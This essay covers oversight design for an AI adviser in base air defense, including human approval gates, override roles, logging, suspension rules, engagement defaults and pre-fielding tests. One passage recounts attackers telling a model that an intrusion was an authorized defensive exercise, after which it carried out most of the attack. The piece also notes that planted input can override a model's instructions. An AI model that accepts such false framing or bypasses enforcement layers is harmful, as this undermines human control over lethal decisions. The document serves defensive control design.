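Suppose the radar detects an object 40 km away, descending toward the base at 250 meters per second. It doesn't answer the IFF signal, and the adviser's model classifies it as a missile with 88% confidence.

| Seconds after detection | Part of the design | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Input check | The base's IFF equipment last received a reply from a known friendly aircraft 14 minutes ago. The limit is five minutes, so the check fails |
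| 2–5 | Narrowed action range | Software removes "engage" from the adviser's options. The adviser recommends further identification and an alert, and people on the base take shelter |
| 5–95 | Human gate | An identification officer compares the track with flight schedules and calls a neighboring radar site, which has followed the object since it left a friendly air base |
| 95–110 | Human gate | An engagement officer decides to hold fire |
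| 110 | Fallback | If nobody had decided by now, the crew would have held fire and kept the alert in force |
| Afterward | Log | Staff record that the object was a friendly jet and trace the IFF fault |

If the check had passed, the adviser could have recommended engagement, but the engagement officer would still have had to approve it.

The log records the recommendation the guardrail blocked, along with the age of each input, the software version, both officers' judgments and the times. Staff later add what the object turned out to be. They need the blocked recommendations to count false stops and the outcomes to count missed cases.

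The deadline of 110 seconds comes from a calculation:

time to decide = (distance − minimum interception distance) ÷ speed − time for the interceptor to get there − launch delay − safety margin

If the crew must hit the object at least 5 km away, it has 140 seconds before the object gets that close. Subtracting 10 seconds to launch the interceptor, 5 seconds for its flight and a 15-second margin leaves 110 seconds. The same allowances give very different deadlines for other threats.

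| Object | Distance at detection | Speed | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drone | 20 km | 50 m/s | 270 seconds |
| Jet or cruise missile | 40 km | 250 m/s | 110 seconds |
| Ballistic missile | 60 km | 1,500 m/s | 7 seconds |

Physics therefore sets the last moment when the crew can fire, much as it sets the last moment when the F-16's recovery system can pull up, but the crew can't use it to determine whether the object is hostile.

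### Who may approve and who may override

Each decision belongs to a named role, and the person who asks for an exception never grants it.

| Decision | Who may make it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Alert people or seek more identification | The adviser's recommendation takes effect without approval | Immediate |
| Fire after a passed check | Engagement officer, after the identification officer's judgment | Until the track's deadline |
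| Fire after a failed check | Engagement officer, with evidence from two sources that the fault doesn't affect | Until the track's deadline |
| Change a limit | A commander outside the crew | Expires after one hour |
| Stop the adviser from recommending engagement | Any member of the crew | Immediate |
| Let it resume | A commander outside the crew | After staff find the cause |

The identification officer sees the radar track, flight schedules, safe corridors, civilian transponder signals and the status of every sensor. The officer sees the adviser's classification only after recording "friendly", "hostile" or "unsure". This follows Talbert's advice that analysts commit to a judgment before they see the software's confidence. On the example track, an officer who saw "missile, 88%" first might have taken the missing IFF reply as confirmation, although the model had already used it.

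An override lets people act on other evidence, but it doesn't restore the blocked recommendation. For instance, if the crew can see a missile through a camera, the engagement officer may order a launch even though the IFF check has failed. The adviser still can't recommend a launch, because its input hasn't improved. The officer takes a few seconds to choose a reason from a short list and name the evidence, and writes a fuller account afterward.

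The log records who overrode which limit, when, on what evidence and with what result. A commander outside the crew reads every entry within a day. If crews override the same limit often and turn out to be right, the limit is probably too strict. A relaxed limit returns to its old value after an hour, to avoid what happened at Citigroup, where a temporary change stayed in place unnoticed for two years.

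CSET recommends that people who use such systems in lethal operations pass an examination for their role. It also proposes a Responsible AI officer in each unit to document system flaws and user mistakes. That officer could also check whether the override entries are complete. On the Gettysburg, the first clear sign of trouble included a radio call from the air to stop shooting, so the design also lets any crew member call a halt without proving that something is wrong.

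### Enforcing authorization outside the model

The simplest way to limit the adviser would be to instruct its model never to recommend engagement after a failed check. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) accepts such instructions as a useful first layer but notes that malicious input can override them. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, cites a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. State-linked attackers falsely described the work to a model as an authorized defensive exercise, and the model then performed most of an intrusion against roughly thirty organizations.

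An enemy probably can't hold a conversation with an air-defense adviser. But it can transmit a false identification code, or plant text in a report that the model reads. The design therefore puts a separate program between the adviser and the rest of the system. The program does four things:

1. It runs the input check and removes any option that the result rules out.
2. It passes on an order to fire only with the engagement officer's approval for that particular track.
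3. It rejects an approval that has expired or that belongs to another track.
4. It writes the log, which the adviser can't edit.

*Designing for Doubt* notes that people can also set stricter conditions for high-risk work in such a program without changing the model. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes a similar layer for robots that combines policy checks, human approval, interruption and logging.

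Only some rules suit such a program. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) gives four conditions: software can observe the event before it happens, the rule gives a sufficiently definite answer, people can tolerate the interruption, and reviewing the event afterward would be too late. A rule against recommending engagement when the last IFF reply is over five minutes old meets all four, provided the crew can still act on other evidence. A person has to apply a rule against engaging aircraft that "behave normally", because it is too vague for software to enforce.

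The separate program can't detect when an officer with valid authority has misread a track. It would have relayed the Gettysburg captain's order, and only the warning about the faulty IFF might have changed the outcome. An attacker who took control of the program would control every limit. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity appropriate to the possible consequences. A stand-alone adviser falls outside that directive, but the program that enforces its limits should meet the same standard.

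### How much review the check creates

Suppose the adviser makes 400 recommendations a day. On an ordinary day, 5% of them rest on inputs outside the validated limits. The check catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Each flagged case takes 10 minutes of staff time, with 90 seconds to identify the object while it is in the air and 8.5 minutes afterward to trace the cause and complete the log.

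Now suppose conditions change, perhaps because the enemy starts jamming or a new type of drone arrives, and 60% of inputs fall outside the limits.

| | Ordinary day | After conditions change |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs outside the limits | 20 | 240 |
| Caught | 18 | 216 |
| Missed | 2 | 24 |
| False stops | 19 | 8 |
| Cases to review | 37 | 224 |
| Staff time | 6 hours 10 minutes | 37 hours 20 minutes |

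The workload is six times as large, although the check makes fewer false stops. Hiring more reviewers would deal with the queue, but not with the increase in the share of passed recommendations that rest on untested inputs, which is harder to notice. On the ordinary day, 363 recommendations pass the check and two of them rest on untested inputs, about one in 180. After the change, 176 pass and 24 rest on untested inputs, about one in seven. Some of those 24 will still be right, but a pass is now much weaker evidence that a recommendation is right.

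The check may also get worse when conditions change, because its 90% catch rate came from tests under the old ones. In the image benchmark of September 2026, the best methods caught only 35% of the most difficult look-alikes. If the adviser's check fell to that level, it would catch 84 of the 240 inputs and miss 156. Staff would then spend 15 hours 20 minutes reviewing 92 cases, less than half the work in the previous example. A manageable queue can therefore be a sign that the check is failing, since more than half of the recommendations that passed in this case would rest on untested inputs.

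### When to suspend the adviser

Suppose the unit keeps one identification officer on duty around the clock and that, after breaks, handovers and other tasks, this leaves 16 hours a day for flagged cases. At 10 minutes each, the unit can review 96 cases, or 24% of the day's 400 recommendations. The largest share of inputs outside the limits that it can handle is

(share it can review − false-stop rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-stop rate)

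which is (0.24 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 22%. An ordinary day's 5% is well within this limit. The changed conditions, at 60%, are far beyond it and would need three officers on duty at all times.

Nobody can observe the true share of inputs outside the limits, so the rule has to use the number of flags. The unit can review 12 cases in three hours, so the adviser stops recommending engagement if the check flags more than 12 in that time. If flags on ordinary days are independent and staff count them in separate three-hour blocks, chance alone would trigger the rule about once every four months. After the change, the check would flag more than nine inputs an hour, so the rule would take effect within about an hour and a half.

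A failing check produces too few flags, so the rule needs a second trigger. Each day, staff examine ten randomly chosen recommendations that passed, and they suspend the adviser if two or more rest on inputs outside the limits. On an ordinary day, the chance of a suspension would be about 1 in 700. If the check's catch rate had dropped to 35%, staff would find the problem about 99% of the time. Finding it could take up to a day, so the sample can't replace the faster count.

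Daily totals also don't show when tracks overlap. Identification takes 90 seconds and the example track allows 110, so one officer can't finish two such tracks that arrive together. Even if flagged tracks arrive independently, a second one will appear during an identification about 1.4 times on an ordinary day and 47 times after the change. Attacks and equipment faults affect many tracks at once, just as the San Francisco power failure affected many robotaxis, so the real overlaps would be worse. A brief overlap doesn't justify suspending the adviser, but a second trained person should be close enough to take over a track within seconds.

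The base's defenses stay on during a suspension. The adviser continues to show tracks and raise alerts, while the crew identifies the tracks by its usual procedures. The drawback is that the crew loses help just when it is busiest. Under the changed conditions, suspension would withhold 152 recommendations based on inputs within the limits to avoid 24 based on inputs outside them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well the crew performs without the recommendations, and exercises can measure this.

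The unit can often suspend only part of the system. If most of the flags come from one faulty radar, the separate program can exclude only that radar's tracks. The unit can also reduce the number of difficult tracks by sending friendly aircraft through an agreed corridor or handing part of its area to a neighboring battery.

### When inaction can kill

Oktenli proposes that a system should pause for a limited time before any high-stakes action and abort if authorization doesn't arrive. Oktenli argues that a person doesn't control an action that finishes before they have time to intervene. This is a good default for a planned strike on a building, but aborting a defense against an incoming missile can also kill people.

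Both kinds of error occurred in Kuwait during the war with Iran in 2026. *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* (Israel National News, relaying a Wall Street Journal report) says an Iranian drone strike killed six US service members. Shortly afterward, a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot mistook three US F-15s for a threat and shot them down. Everyone aboard survived. The account shows why a crew that has just seen a drone get through would be reluctant to wait for approval, though it doesn't suggest that slow approval caused the six deaths.

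A simple comparison shows when waiting is the better choice. Let p be the probability that the object is hostile, H the expected deaths if a hostile object gets through, and F the expected deaths if the crew fires at something that isn't hostile. Holding fire costs p × H lives on average, and firing costs (1 − p) × F. Firing costs fewer lives if

p > F ÷ (F + H)

The table takes H as six.

| If the object isn't hostile, it is | F | Fire only if the probability that it is hostile exceeds |
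|---|---|---|
| A false radar track, with a small risk to nearby aircraft | 0.1 | 2% |
| A two-seat jet | 2 | 25% |
| An airliner carrying 150 people | 150 | 96% |

The airliner case has a precedent. The American Homefront Project (2025) recalls that in 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which had an earlier version of the Gettysburg's combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board. The crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter descending to attack.

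On the example track, the crew can't use the model's 88% as p because the input check failed. They can start from experience instead. If 60 friendly aircraft and two missiles had approached from that direction during the past week, p would be about 3%, well below the 25% threshold for a jet. That favors holding fire even if the neighboring radar site doesn't answer. An enemy who knew this could send missiles along the same route, so the crew would have to update the figure after every attack.

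If the alert gets people into shelter and reduces the expected deaths from six to one, the threshold for a two-seat jet rises from 25% to 67%. The alert does little harm and makes it safer to wait for identification, so it should go ahead without approval. The comparison leaves out other losses. For example, a missile that destroyed the radar would expose the base to the next attack, which raises H. A real rule would also have to comply with the law of war.

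These considerations lead to different defaults.

| Possible action | What happens if nobody decides in time |
|---|---|
| Alert, shelter or further identification | It goes ahead |
| Fire at an object that could be an aircraft | The crew holds fire and keeps the alert in force |
| Fire at a ballistic missile, sensors working | A separate automatic defense fires if the commander authorized it in advance |
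| Fire at a ballistic missile, sensors faulty | The automatic defense fires only if an independent radar confirms the missile and no friendly aircraft is near its path |

A recommendation is nearly useless to someone with seven seconds to decide, so defense against ballistic missiles can't depend on the adviser. The commander has to decide beforehand where and when the automatic defense may fire, and the authorization should include both limits. Scharre notes that the original US directive required only a time limit on autonomous weapons, and that the 2023 version added a geographic one.

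The last row is the hardest case. If the base has no independent radar, the rule is to hold fire, which might let a real missile through. Firing on the faulty radar alone might repeat the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003. Software can't settle that choice, and if the commander doesn't settle it in advance, a crew will have seven seconds to decide.

Military policy already varies its defaults in this way. The superseded text of the Department of Defense directive in effect made firing the fallback in one situation and holding fire the fallback in another. It allowed supervised autonomous weapons to select and engage targets other than people when defending staffed bases and vehicles against attacks that were too fast or too numerous. But if an uncrewed vehicle with a semi-autonomous weapon lost communications, the weapon was not to pick new targets by itself.

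### Published architectures with approval gates

Several published designs for military AI require a person's approval before any use of force. None of them reports a test in military operations or exercises.

Oktenli's proposal comes closest to the gate in this design. It treats the AI system as a black box and controls only its authority to act, which suits a military that buys software it can't inspect. The system needs more human involvement as the stakes rise or trust in its inputs falls. The four possible outcomes are to act, hand the decision to a person, hold or abort. Oktenli doesn't say how long a hold should last or what to do when aborting is the more dangerous option.

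*Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* describes a related platform that uses a small vehicle and simulations for experiments on unreliable sensors, limited authority and recovery. Such experiments can show whether the software follows its rules. But they don't test situations in which inaction is dangerous, because a rover can usually stop safely.

Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, design a system of AI agents for the Brazilian armed forces and include a joint air-defense example. At the tactical level, the agents may only raise alerts and make suggestions, and a person must authorize anything that affects a weapon. No prototype exists yet, but Braga and colleagues suggest measuring a future one by the time it saves, the quality of its recommendations, how many of them can be traced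 to their sources, its resistance to attack, and the burden on reviewers.

They measure that burden by the time to approval and how often people override the system. Both measures are useful, but neither shows whether reviewers notice mistakes, so the test should also include planted errors, as Anthropic's study of approval prompts did.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, address a different concern, that a company could change or withdraw a model a military depends on. Their architecture keeps routing, limits, logs and final approval under state control and makes each model replaceable. The military can also stay on a chosen version or return to an earlier one. They warn that a system that blocks everything when a model is unavailable may be safer than one that lets everything through, but is brittle without a replacement model. They describe their argument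 as conceptual rather than empirically validated.

*The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), a paper from outside the military, gives the most detailed treatment of delays. It sets a time limit for each answer from an automated checker. If an answer is late, the system blocks high-risk actions, while lower-risk ones may proceed if the system logs them and escalates the case. Repeated delays switch the whole system to a reduced mode. This resembles the suspension rule above, except that a slow human reviewer can't be restarted the way an automated checker can.

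| Design | Who or what approves | If approval doesn't come | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oktenli | A person, for high-stakes actions | Abort | None reported for military use; related rover testbed |
| Braga and colleagues | A person, for anything that affects weapons | No default given | None yet; measures proposed |
| Wei and Shu | Designated people or institutions | No action on the model's output alone | None; conceptual |
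| *The Alignment Flywheel* | An automated checker | Depends on the risk | Prototype, not military |

The two middle designs don't need a firing default as long as they only make suggestions, since the crew can act without them. But a crew that has come to depend on a system may struggle when the suggestions stop, so its designers still need to plan for that.

### Tests before fielding and after each change

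The Pentagon's AI office and two research organizations published a process for approving such systems in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Developers write down what the system must achieve and which risks are unacceptable, then collect evidence to argue that it meets these requirements. The system counts as assured only once stakeholders have reviewed and accepted that argument. Each program sets its own performance requirements and decides who is responsible. For the adviser, a commander and an independent tester should therefore agree on the pass marks before anyone sees the results.

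The adviser would go through four stages, each with an approval at the end:

1. *Recorded tracks.* Testers replay old tracks and add faults such as stale IFF data, a wrong clock or a lost data link. To be 95% confident that the check catches at least 90% of such faults, they need 29 representative cases in a row without a miss, or 46 cases with one miss.
2. *Silent operation.* The adviser runs at a real base, but the crew doesn't see its output. In 30 days it would make 12,000 recommendations, about 600 of them on inputs outside the limits. Testers can count false stops without endangering anyone, though a quiet month may contain no missiles at all.
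3. *Exercises with crews.* Crews defend the base with and without the adviser. The scenarios include an IFF fault just before a shift change, several flagged tracks at once, and a day on which 60% of inputs fall outside the limits. Testers measure wrong launches, missed threats and decision times.
4. *Limited use.* The adviser may recommend identification and alerts during real operations, but not engagement. The final approval adds engagement for the objects, places and hours that the tests covered.

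Testers also attack the separate program by trying to release a launch order using an expired approval, using an approval for another track, and planting false text in the model's inputs. They cut the program's power and network connection to see whether each default takes effect. A failure in any of these tests should block the system's approval, however accurate the adviser's classifications are.

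*Safe and Effective* (CNAS, 2025) recommends that the Pentagon supply common, validated simulation tools so that programs don't each build their own. Such tools would help with scenarios too dangerous or too rare to stage. CNAS also wants officials to turn broad principles into measures that testers can assess. For "appropriate human judgment", one measure could be the share of planted errors that the engagement officer catches before the deadline during the exercises.

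Approval is valid only while the conditions it was based on still hold. Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone identifies an unanticipated risk. They count retraining a model as a common modification.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Everything, including the input check's thresholds |
| New radar or IFF software | Input check, separate program and crew exercises |
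| New region or enemy tactics | Recorded tracks, silent operation and crew exercises |
| New crew or a long break from training | Crew exercises |
| New limit or flagging threshold | Recorded tracks and review workload |

The crew belongs in the table because people's skills and teamwork change too. The Gettysburg had operated with its carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before it shot down the jet. CSET recommends certifying units regularly as well as certifying the software. Under such a rule, the Gettysburg might have had to practice with the group before taking charge of its air defense.

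Commanders will be under pressure to shorten these steps. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports on a November memo that aims to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approvals for buying and fielding weapons against drones. Some of the delay is avoidable, because a computer can replay thousands of recorded tracks overnight. Exercises with crews take longer, and a unit that needs an urgent update may not have time for them. Such a unit can install the update with engagement recommendations switched off, or keep using the previous version within its approved limits.
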